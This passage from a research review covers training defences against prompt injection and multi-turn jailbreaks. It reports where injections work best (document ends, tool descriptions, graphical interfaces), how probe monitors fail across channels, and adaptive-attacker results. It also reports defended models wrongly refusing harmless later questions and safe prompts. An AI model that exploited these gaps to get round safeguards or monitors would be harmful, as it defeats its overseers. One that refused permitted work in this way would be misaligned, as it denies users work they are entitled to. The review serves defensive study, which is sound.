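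The near-zero success rates also depended on precise labels. In the training examples, only the planted command was labeled untrusted, while the document around it counted as permitted text. A real application can seldom identify which sentence of a web page is the attack. If it labels the whole page as untrusted, the model will suppress the useful content along with the command, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their general test of usefulness used open-ended instructions, so it doesn't measure how well the model works with untrusted documents. To summarize a page safely, a model has to use the page's information without obeying its commands, and a label for the page's origin doesn't distinguish the information from the commands.

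## What do injection defences learn from where the injections sit?

Besides role perception and attack memorization, a model can learn a simpler defence based on where injections appear. If the injections in its training data are always in the same place, the model can learn to ignore whatever appears there. It would then do well on tests that put injections in that place, but it might obey injections that appear elsewhere or ignore a real instruction in the place where it learned to expect injections.

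### Where the training data put the planted instruction

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published the instruction hierarchy, a method of training models on conflicts between roles. StruQ, from the same year, puts untrusted data in a separate message type from the instruction. It inserts other instructions into the data and fine-tunes the model to answer only the instruction outside the data. SecAlign keeps this separation but uses preference training.

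Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe how SecAlign builds each example from two unrelated tasks. One supplies the real instruction and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The other supplies the instruction to plant in the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The good reply g answers the real instruction, and the bad reply b answers the planted one. For the combined prompt x, training minimizes

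L = −log σ( β log[π(g | x) / π₀(g | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

The formula has no term for roles. SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, which was also the end of the prompt. A model could therefore lower the loss equally well by ignoring instructions in the data or by ignoring the last instruction it received.

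### A model that stopped distinguishing the roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out a similar ambiguity in the data for StruQ and the instruction hierarchy in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. The attacks appear only in the lower-ranking role, in both training and testing, so a model could score well either by telling the roles apart or by memorizing the attacks.

To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on the instruction hierarchy. They then wrote 50 prompts in ten fields, such as finance and law. The system message told the model to decline certain requests, and the user made one. The researchers put a sentence telling the model to drop its constraints in either the user's message or the system message.

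The original model refused 100% of the time when the override came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message, so it gave the override more weight when it came from the role with the authority to change the rules. Fine-tuning almost eliminated this difference, with the model refusing 99.8% of the time when the override came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message.

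This was a reconstruction of the training on an older model, so it doesn't show what OpenAI's own training achieved. The system message also contradicted itself when it contained the override, so refusal was defensible. But if the training had taught the model to tell the roles apart, we would expect the difference between the two conditions to grow, and it nearly disappeared.

### Task types and the start of the text

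Wang and colleagues then removed attacks from the training data, so that a model could not succeed by memorizing them. In their data, the system message always gives the instruction and the user's message is always data to be processed. For example, the system message asks the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's message asks what would happen if humans lived forever. The right answer is "hypothetical". The training data consisted of about 2,300 such examples.

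The tests used real attacks from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to get past a model's instructions. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B responded correctly.

| Attacks | Before training | Original examples | With swapped examples added | Original examples, shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
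| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The original examples helped, but the model still obeyed some easy attacks, including a user's request for a grammar check. The tasks set by system messages in the training data included grammar checks. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was identifying instructions by the type of task, so they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model's answers hardly changed, although the swap should have reversed which text it obeyed.

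They corrected this shortcut by adding swapped examples to the training data. Each kind of task then appeared in both roles, so the model could tell only from a task's role whether to carry it out. The success rate rose from 33% to 96% on one Tensor Trust set and from 33% to 72% on the other.

The repaired model had another shortcut. When general remarks about being an AI assistant came before the main instruction in the system message, the model became much more likely to obey the user's text. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertion. These remarks had a much smaller effect when they came after the main instruction.

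The inserted remarks were themselves instructions, so the researchers also tested the effect of distance alone. They inserted meaningless filler and, separately, changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In both cases, the model followed the main instruction less the further that instruction was from the start. It seemed to follow whatever came first and treat all later text alike. This matches the role-probe results, in which untagged text at the start of a conversation looked like system text.

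Examples with filler before the main instruction reduced this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expect such repairs to continue indefinitely, as each new dataset allows new shortcuts. They propose a stronger signal of the boundary between roles. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position

k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1, where d is 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same. With the original examples, the shift raised accuracy on the Tensor Trust extraction attacks from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma. Extra training of the role tags' own embeddings had little effect. The shift also cost little, since accuracy on ordinary password checks fell from 98% to 96% or 97%.

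The Tensor Trust results show that better coverage in the data worked better than the new signal against Llama's task-type shortcut. But with the swapped examples included, models with shifted positions did better than those without on every set of attacks. The shift still marks a boundary by position, and these tests had only one system message and one user message. It isn't clear that one gap would be enough for a long conversation with tools, which has many boundaries.

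### Ignoring the last instruction

Chen and colleagues found the corresponding shortcut in SecAlign. An agent's prompt often begins with a system message full of rules, and the user's request comes last because no tool has returned any data yet. A Llama-3.3-70B model trained with injections only at the end tended to ignore that request. When a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

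Chen and colleagues changed the training data so that the planted instruction came at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, a fake reply and a new instruction followed the data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools, the model then completed 84.5% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, up from 15.5%. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. The earlier 0% was partly a side effect of the fault, because a model that returns nothing can't carry out an injected instruction.

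The source of the training replies also mattered. Both versions learned from replies that the model itself had written before the defensive training. When the researchers varied the injection's position but used replies from an older OpenAI model, as the original SecAlign did, the agent again completed only 15.5% of the tasks, so neither change was enough alone. The training must also have helped in some way besides avoiding the shortcut, because the final model did better than the undefended one, which completed 59.8%.

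The training examples were ordinary instructions with no tools, yet the defense worked in agents. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. Resistance to injection can therefore carry over to a new dialogue state without tool use in the training data. It did require changing a regularity in the data that let the model succeed in training by following the wrong rule.

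### Refusing a harmless second question

An ordinary question's position in the prompt can also determine whether a defended model answers it. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. The table shows the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

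| Model | Defense | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama-3 answered the first question in each prompt correctly 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, it refused 14% of the first questions and 66% of the second. When each prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ responded less and less to the later ones.

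Both questions came from the same benchmark and neither resembled an attack, so their content can hardly explain such large differences. StruQ and SecAlign train models to answer one instruction and ignore another that comes later, and this training seems to have carried over to legitimate questions. StruQ caused more refusals of the second question than SecAlign did in Llama-3, but fewer in Mistral.

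The defenses also learned from surface content. Li and colleagues found that inserting one word common in attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, and that accuracy on unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%. A defended model may therefore rely on several shortcuts, and removing the position shortcut would leave the others.

### Detectors have the same problem

Some applications use a separate model to screen documents before the assistant reads them. This model only has to detect whether a document contains an injection, so it doesn't need to distinguish roles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained detectors on injections at the start, middle or end of documents. Each detector did well at the position it was trained on and much worse at the others, though those trained on the middle transferred best.

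The researchers' full training set therefore covered all three positions, with 40% clean documents, 15% with an injection at the start, 30% in the middle and 15% at the end. They found that injections at the end were the most effective against language models. Training only on injections at the end covers the most dangerous position but risks teaching the model to react to the position itself.

Even when the training data covers every position equally, a defence may handle a new kind of attack better at some positions than at others. The researchers trained another model to find and remove injections, using the same planted instructions at all three positions. They then tested it on attacks that included a fake reply, which the training data lacked. It removed 97.7% of these injections at the end of a document but only 61.7% at the start and 42.3% in the middle.

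### One instruction through different channels

An injection can also reach an agent through a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls the tool. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, compared this channel with tool results and user messages in ten open models. For each of 98 cases, they put the same malicious instruction either in the user's message or in text from a tool. Both conditions offered the same tools, and an attack counted as successful if the model made a particular harmful call. They measured the effect of the channel as

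difference = ASR(tool text) − ASR(user's message, same tools)

where ASR is the attack success rate. The average difference was −11.6 percentage points for models whose developers advertise them for agent use and −35.8 points for general-purpose models. A drop is desirable here, because text from a tool should have less authority than a user's message.

Making tools available also had a large effect. With the instruction in the user's message, success rose from 24.3% without tools to 52.5% with them for the agent models, and from 54.0% to 77.7% for the general-purpose models. Scoring also differed between the two conditions, because a language model judged many of the answers given without tools.

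The two kinds of tool text produced very different results. The table's rates for the user's message are calculated from the reported rates and differences.

| Models | Attack designed for | Success in that channel | Same attacks in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tool description | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent | Tool result | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| General-purpose | Tool description | 46.0% | 90.0% |
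| General-purpose | Tool result | 16.7% | 43.4% |

Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool results as data. Attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% of the time in results, but these rates come from different sets of cases, 50 for descriptions and 24 for results. The cases designed for results were also much less successful when placed in the user's message, so part of the gap comes from weaker attacks.

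The user-message rates allow a fairer comparison. For the agent models, moving the instruction from the user's message to a description lowered the success rate by about 12%, while moving it to a result lowered the rate by about 74%. This difference supports the conclusion. For the general-purpose models, the reductions were about 49% and 62%, so the channels differed much less.

Training could plausibly produce this pattern. Developers usually write tool descriptions, and a model has to follow them to call tools correctly. Defensive training concentrates on documents and other retrieved data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, which also put injections in data returned by function calls. A model trained this way would learn to follow tool descriptions but get little training in resisting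 injections placed in them. The channel study didn't examine training data, so this explanation is untested.

### Can a probe recognize an injection in another channel?

Syed and Yasaei trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B to distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones. They had to match the two sets for length, because earlier probes had reached perfect accuracy from length alone. The final probes were between 87% and 100% accurate when tested on the channel they were trained on. But probes trained on user messages did little better than guessing on tool descriptions, and vice versa.

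This seems to conflict with Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that a harm direction from chat still works when tools are present. One reason for the difference is that their harmful requests always came from the user, and only the surrounding text and tools changed. In the channel study, the instruction moved from the user's message to a tool description, so the speaker role changed too.

The measures also differ. Rodríguez and colleagues used AUROC, which stays the same if every score falls by the same amount, while Syed and Yasaei measured accuracy with a fixed cutoff, which can drop to chance after such a shift. The two results may therefore be compatible, and measuring AUROC for the transferred probes would help show whether they are.

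The probes may also have learned the typical wording of each channel, since they had only 50 malicious prompts per channel and could use thousands of activations. If so, poor transfer would be weak evidence about whether the model recognizes malicious instructions in both channels.

Syed and Yasaei instead suggest that the models encode the danger in a way that linear probes miss. As evidence, they report that swapping late activations between malicious and harmless prompts also shifted the output. But late activations determine the output however the model encodes information, and the linear probes did work within each channel. The evidence better supports the practical conclusion that a monitor trained on user messages can fail on tool descriptions, much as a detector trained on one position fails at others. The probes covered only tool descriptions, so they don't explain why injections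 in tool results succeed less often.

### Current models by channel and number of attempts

Developers publish little about where injections sit in their training data, but some report test results by channel. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with attacks taken from public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one of these competitions, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

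The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that worked well across models. The table shows the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with filters that passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, although this made almost no difference to the success rate for Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so these results do not cover its newest model.

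The results also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate rose to 4.8%. The new attacks may have been harder, but the change shows that a low score on one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a low score on another.

Most of the remaining successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through graphical interfaces. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% there, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Claude Opus 4.6 had shown the same weakness in February. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The tasks and attacks differ between channels, so these figures don't show that the channel itself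 causes the weakness.

Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives one robustness score, 0.963 out of 1, for known attacks through connectors to outside services. The previous model scored 0.998.

Models also look safer against fixed attacks than they are against an attacker who adapts. In a test described in the September card, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 31 of the 40 scenarios. It broke 27 against Opus 5 with reasoning on, but only 7 against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Shi and colleagues likewise found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

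This attacker had an unusual advantage because it had practiced on the same scenarios. Even so, Fable 5.1 looked almost completely secure in coding in the fixed test, with an attack success rate of 0.3% after 15 attempts. Adding a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them lowered the share of successful attempts to 2.05%, but the attacker still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios.

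## Which training data would cover the space of dialogue states?

Varying the position of planted instructions removed one shortcut from injection defenses, and putting refusals later in training answers helped models refuse partway through an answer. Both fixes added examples from a neglected part of the dialogue state. Covering the whole state is harder because there are too many combinations of turn, history, role, tools and progress to write examples for all of them, and because the model's own replies help determine which combinations it will encounter.

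### States that the model creates for itself

Robotics researchers encountered the second problem long before chatbots. In imitation learning, an expert such as a human driver demonstrates a task, and a program learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this often fails. The training data contain only the situations the expert got into. After its first mistake, the program may be in a situation the expert never faced, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

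Suppose the program errs with probability q per step in the expert's situations, and the task has T steps. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to

T × q × T = T²q

With q = 0.01 and T = 20, this limit is 4 mistakes. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, we would expect only 0.2.

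Ross and colleagues saw this when they trained a program to steer a kart in a video game, on a track it could fall off. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. In a second game, the program's character often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no example of getting free.

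Their solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the program on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. Under certain conditions, the extra penalty from the program's mistakes grows only in proportion to uTq, where q is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. The factor u is the largest penalty one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterward, so the guarantee is strongest when mistakes are easy to repair.

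A conversation has the same structure. The standard safety example is a careful refusal with no conversation before it. In use, the model's own earlier replies are part of the conversation, and it may already have helped too much in some of them. A version of DAgger for dialogue would let the model converse, have a person or a stronger model write the right reply at every turn, and train on those replies.

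Training a model to resist attackers is harder than training a program to steer a kart, because the track stays the same however the program drives, while an attacker can change tactics after training. An attacker may also be able to edit the conversation history or write the start of the model's answer, which puts the model in states it would never reach alone. Training on the model's own conversations therefore has to include hostile users and states that the model didn't create.

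### When can single-turn training protect a conversation?

Multi-turn data would be less important if training on single requests carried over to later turns. *TRACE*, which uses 400 training examples, all single-turn, includes a mathematical analysis of when this can happen.

Two models can behave identically on every training example, yet in a new conversation of T turns, one can give T unsafe replies and the other none. Low training loss alone therefore guarantees nothing about behavior in new conversations. This holds for any finite dataset, including one made of long dialogues.

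Small risks accumulate over turns, as they do over repeated attempts. If the probability of an unsafe reply is at least p at every turn before the first failure, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, which is 64% for p = 0.05 and T = 20. The turns don't have to be independent. The assumption that the risk never drops below p fits a persistent attacker better than an ordinary user, but even under attack some histories lower the risk, such as those that contain a recent refusal.

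The positive result is an upper limit on the risk after training:

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))]B + L

The symbols refer to positions in a conversation where the next token could be unsafe:

- R is the expected number of unsafe replies that the trained model gives in the conversation.
- B is the risk budget. It adds up the probability that the original model would give to unsafe tokens at all these positions, in the conversations that the trained model has.
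- ρ (rho) is the share of B at covered positions. A covered position has a counterpart in the training data with the same harmful aim, where training made unsafe tokens less likely.
- Δ (delta) is the strength of that effect. Training divided the probability of unsafe tokens at the counterpart by at least e^Δ.
- ε (epsilon) is the transfer slack, which limits how much a covered position may differ from its counterpart. In the trained model, unsafe tokens may be up to e^ε times as likely in the conversation as at the counterpart. In the original model, they may be up to e^ε times as likely at the counterpart as in the conversation.
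- L is leakage, the total increase in the probability of unsafe tokens at positions without coverage.

The slack appears twice because the conversation is compared with the training data once for each model. Moving from the conversation to its counterpart can raise the risk by a factor of up to e^ε, training lowers it by a factor of e^Δ, and moving back can raise it by up to e^ε again. At most e^(2ε−Δ) of the original risk remains at covered positions.

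Suppose there is no leakage, ρ is 0.6, Δ is 3 and ε is 0.5. Training has made unsafe tokens about 20 times less likely at the counterparts, but the slack of 2ε reduces the exponent from 3 to 2, which leaves e^(−2), or about 14%, of the covered risk. The limit is then 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4, or 48% of B. Positions without coverage account for 40 of those 48 percentage points, so stronger training on the same examples could never bring the limit below 40%. If ε is 1.5 instead, 2ε equals Δ and the limit is all of B, so training may not reduce the risk in the conversation at all, even though it did on the training examples.

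If models had learned a general rule, the slack ε would be small, because the dialogue state would hardly affect the response to a given harmful aim. If they had learned a rule tied to particular states, ε would be large wherever the state differed from the training examples, and only data from similar states would help. ε could also be large if a model recognized the harmful aim but did not refuse, because ε depends only on what the model writes. Many-shot prompts probably make ε large, because the history changes the model's behavior even though the final request stays the same.

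The bound doesn't prove that *TRACE* or any other method makes conversations safe. The study never estimates ρ, Δ, ε or L for a real model. B also places the original model in conversations that an attacker had with the trained one. The attacker might have taken a different route against the original, so B isn't the original model's own risk, and a value of R below B doesn't show that training reduced the risk. Finally, B adds up probabilities over tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns. If B were 12 in a five-turn conversation, 48% of it would be about 5.8 unsafe replies, more than the conversation could contain.

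### Halving multi-turn attacks with 400 single-turn examples

The experiment gives more direct evidence of transfer. *TRACE* training gives more weight to tokens in the safe reply that lead toward a refusal, which it finds by comparing the model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. It also trains the model to assign lower probability to the harmful token and its likely alternatives at selected positions in the harmful reply. A penalty limits how much training changes the model's other abilities.

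The researchers trained five open models and tested them with seven multi-turn attacks. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful. The reported average success rate fell from 52.81% to 28.98%, but the first figure matches the average for W-DOOR, an earlier training method that the researchers ran on the same examples, not the rate before training. The table gives averages over the seven attacks, calculated from the published results.

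| Model | Before training | W-DOOR | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 59.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | Unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 59.0% | 34.4% |

The published results for the original Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, probably because of a copying error. Excluding Qwen-3.5-27B, the average fell from 56.4% before training to 28.9% after it. Six of the seven W-DOOR results for Qwen-3.6-27B also match those for Llama, so the comparison with W-DOOR is less certain than the comparison with the original models.

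These results count against the view that models learn to refuse only in the dialogue states they saw in training. Every training example was the first turn of a conversation, yet the training roughly halved the success rate of attacks that develop over many turns.

The data also covered states in which an answer was already under way, because training acted at many positions inside the harmful replies. Different conversations can end in similar harmful answers, so this training may have helped at later turns without any examples of them. Attacks that worked at turn 1 also counted as successes, so some of the improvement may have come from the first reply.

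The examples alone were not enough. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven earlier methods used the same 400 examples and raised the average success rate above the original model's. Removing *TRACE*'s weighting of tokens in the safe reply raised the rate on Llama from 27.1% to 50.4%. Whether single-turn data transfers therefore depends heavily on how the training method uses it.

General caution explains part of the gain. Llama refused 5.5% of XSTest's safe prompts before training and 17.2% afterward. With a weaker penalty setting, it refused 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%. Its average attack success rate at that setting was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR, so most of the advantage over W-DOOR remained when both models refused safe prompts about equally often.

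The remaining failures were concentrated in the longest attack, X-Teaming, which used about 70 turns per request and still succeeded against the five trained models 54% of the time on average. If every turn carried the same risk, a failure rate of only 1.1% per turn would produce that result. The real risk surely varied, but a model would need a very low failure rate per turn to withstand such a long attack.

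### Training on generated conversations

A more direct approach is to train on conversations. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, did this with two small Qwen models that read images and text. Their training has three stages:

- *Building the user's side.* Another model expands single requests into user messages for up to ten turns. Some conversations are harmless, some hide a risk, and some are strong attacks that had already worked on a fixed model.
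- *Demonstrations.* An attacking model adapts the messages to the conversation so far, and an expert model writes the replies. The researchers kept only conversations in which every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average, which left 12,934 with an average of 6.2 turns.
- *Practice.* In reinforcement learning on 2,000 further conversations, the model being trained writes its own replies. A tutor model scores each reply and writes the next attack in response to it.

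The reward for a whole conversation combines its worst turn with its average:

reward = λ × (lowest score of any turn) + (1 − λ) × (average score)

The constant λ is between 0 and 1. The first term prevents nine good replies from making up for a dangerous tenth, which they could do with the average alone.

The practice stage resembles DAgger in that the data cover the states the model's own replies create. However, the model receives only a score rather than an expert's correct reply.

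Hu and colleagues compared training the smaller model on single-turn examples with training it on multi-turn examples. The table gives the results on multi-turn tests. A conversation counted as safe if its average score was at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the threshold for helpfulness was similarly strict.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 27.1% |
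| Single-turn demonstrations | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| Single-turn demonstrations and practice | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Multi-turn demonstrations | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Multi-turn demonstrations and practice | 55.5% | 70.2% |

Single-turn demonstrations helped, but multi-turn ones helped much more. Practice improved the result only when it took place in conversations. Multi-turn training also helped with single requests. The full method raised the safety score on these from 48.3% to 81.8%, compared with 73.5% for the best existing single-turn method in the study.

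Most of the benefit didn't depend on attacks that adapt to the model. Removing the tutor's adaptive attacks from the full method lowered safety by only 4.5 points, to 51.1%, while removing the demonstrations lowered it to 24.5%. A model that fails almost every conversation may need to see good behavior before it can learn much from practice.

Two things could exaggerate the advantage of multi-turn data. A six-turn conversation contains six replies to learn from, so the multi-turn model may have had more training material. The test conversations also came from much the same generation process as the training data. On SafeMT, an independent benchmark, the full method's gain was smaller but still large, from 42.3% to 67.0%.

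Hu and colleagues also report that methods trained on single turns do much worse in conversations. One of them, TIS, scored 73.2% on single requests and 26.9% on conversations. But a conversation is harder to pass than a single request. If each reply had an independent 73.2% chance of a perfect score, all six replies in a conversation would be perfect only 15% of the time, even if safety did not decline at later turns. The two tests also used different passing scores. The drop is therefore weak evidence that dialogue state matters. The comparison of training data avoids these problems because it uses the same multi-turn test throughout.

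The conversations may not need to come from the model being trained. *MUSE* (2025) generated attack dialogues against Llama-3-8B and used them to train Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three became more resistant to multi-turn attacks, with attack success rates up to 24% lower than after standard direct preference optimization. Models that fail in similar ways may benefit from one another's conversations, although a fixed set of dialogues can't adapt as a model's behavior changes.

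### Repairing an agent's own failures

For agents, the history includes actions as well as words, and a bad action can change every later state. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) train agents on corrected versions of their own failures. They first run the agent on tasks and record cases where it obeys an injection, helps with harm, refuses a legitimate task or uses its tools incorrectly. The same model then receives the task, its failed attempt and feedback on what went wrong, and proposes several repairs.

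Many of these repairs are bad, so a separate check scores each one for security, usefulness, excessive refusal and valid tool use. Where possible, the check resets the environment and carries out the proposed actions. It discards repairs that don't meet a minimum standard for usefulness, excessive refusal or valid tool use. It also discards any repair if another scores better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The agent trains on the selected repairs, and the process repeats with the agent's new failures.

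After two rounds, the success rate of injections against Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo fell from 81.2% to 54.0%. The agent completed 39.2% of its tasks under attack, up from 13.2%. On AgentHarm, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. Unwanted refusals on AgentDojo also fell slightly, so the agent didn't become safer just by doing less.

Unlike DAgger, this method needs no expert to demonstrate the right action, but it can repair only failures that the check detects and the model can correct. The test tasks were new to the agent but came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks. More than half of the injections still worked, and the improvement was much larger for harmful requests than for injections, even though the training included failures of both kinds.

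Other agent datasets are deliberately varied. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on harmful tasks, harmless tasks and tasks that an agent can do either safely or unsafely. The tasks include single-step and multi-step ones, with and without tools. Such a dataset covers more dialogue states than one made of chats, but it can still leave out important combinations, such as harmful requests that arrive late in a task.

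### Counting the combinations

A developer could choose the combinations systematically. Suppose we divide the dialogue state as follows:

- Six turn depths, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
- Five roles in which the decisive text can appear: system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool.
- Four stages of a task: not started, just begun, halfway and about to take the final action.
- Tools available or not.
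- Three answer positions: before the first word, after a sentence and after a page.

Together these give 6 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 720 combinations, or cells. With 100 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each, filling every cell would take 144,000 examples. Some cells are impossible, such as a tool result in a conversation that has never had tools, but most can occur.

A much smaller set can include every pair of values, so that each turn depth appears with each role, each role with each task stage, and so on. It needs at least 30 cells, because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of turn depth and role and each cell contains only one of them. If we ignore the impossible cells, 30 are also enough. Number the turn depths i = 0 to 5 and the roles j = 0 to 4, and make one cell for each pair, with

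task stage = (i + j) mod 4

answer position = (i − j) mod 3

tools = (⌊i/2⌋ + j) mod 2

Here "mod" gives the remainder after division, and ⌊i/2⌋ is i/2 rounded down. Every pair of values then appears at least once. Covering the 100 requests and their counterparts would take 6,000 examples instead of 144,000. That is less than half the number of conversations Hu and colleagues used for demonstrations.

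Pairs of state variables are a reasonable place to start because two variables can have a joint effect that neither has alone. In the *History Anchors* experiments, for example, a history of harmful actions had much more influence when the system message also asked for consistency. Training data that varied only one of these at a time would not have included that combination.

But pairwise coverage would miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. A model might refuse at turn 8 without tools and at turn 1 with tools, and stop a half-written answer in both cases, yet continue one at turn 8 with tools. The five variables have 580 combinations of three values, each from a different variable. Each cell contains 10 of them, so 30 cells contain at most 300 and leave out at least 280. Covering all of them would take at least 120 cells.

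The grid also gives no evidence about states between or beyond its values. Training at 32 turns doesn't show what happens at 200, and the many-shot experiments didn't answer the same question for prompts longer than those in training.

Pairwise coverage also treats every pair as equally important, whereas ρ in the bound weights each position by its risk. A dataset could include all the pairs and still have a low ρ if most of the danger lay in a few missing cells. A practical approach would combine the grid with the DAgger idea by training on the 30 cells, testing the model on a random sample of the other 690, and adding examples wherever it failed. This would find common failures with three or more causes, but the sample could easily miss rare ones.

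### Harmless examples in every cell

Covering the states with only harmful examples would create a new shortcut. Suppose every training example at turn 8 with tools ended in a refusal, while the harmless examples were all single-turn chats. The model could then do well by refusing whenever it was at turn 8 with tools. To prevent this, the share of examples that call for refusal should be about the same in every state, so that the state alone doesn't predict whether to refuse. The harmless examples also have to resemble the harmful ones, or the model could tell them apart by topic or wording.

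Agents need a third kind of training example, in which a web page contains a planted instruction but the user's task is legitimate. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the task, because refusing the whole task would be safe but wouldn't help the user.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer through its graphical interface, using 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks, 460 of tasks completed safely despite a hazard, and 81 refusals. They made the hazard examples by adding a danger, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake login page, to ordinary tasks without changing the user's goal. To test the effect of each kind of example, they then trained versions of the model on different mixtures for the same number of steps.

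| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The "harm avoided" column uses the tasks from Ding and colleagues' study, in which harmless instructions lead to harm as the agent carries them out. The 81 refusals made up only 3% of the full dataset, but removing them reduced harm avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. A few examples can evidently have a large effect when the existing data contain no examples of when the agent should stop.

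Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals left harm avoidance about the same but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 49.7% to 43.2%. The examples of continuing safely therefore seem to have protected the agent's usefulness. But the measure of harm avoidance doesn't distinguish an agent that finishes a task safely from one that refuses or fails. The full mixture of all three kinds of example had only a small advantage over a mixture with refusals but no hazard examples.

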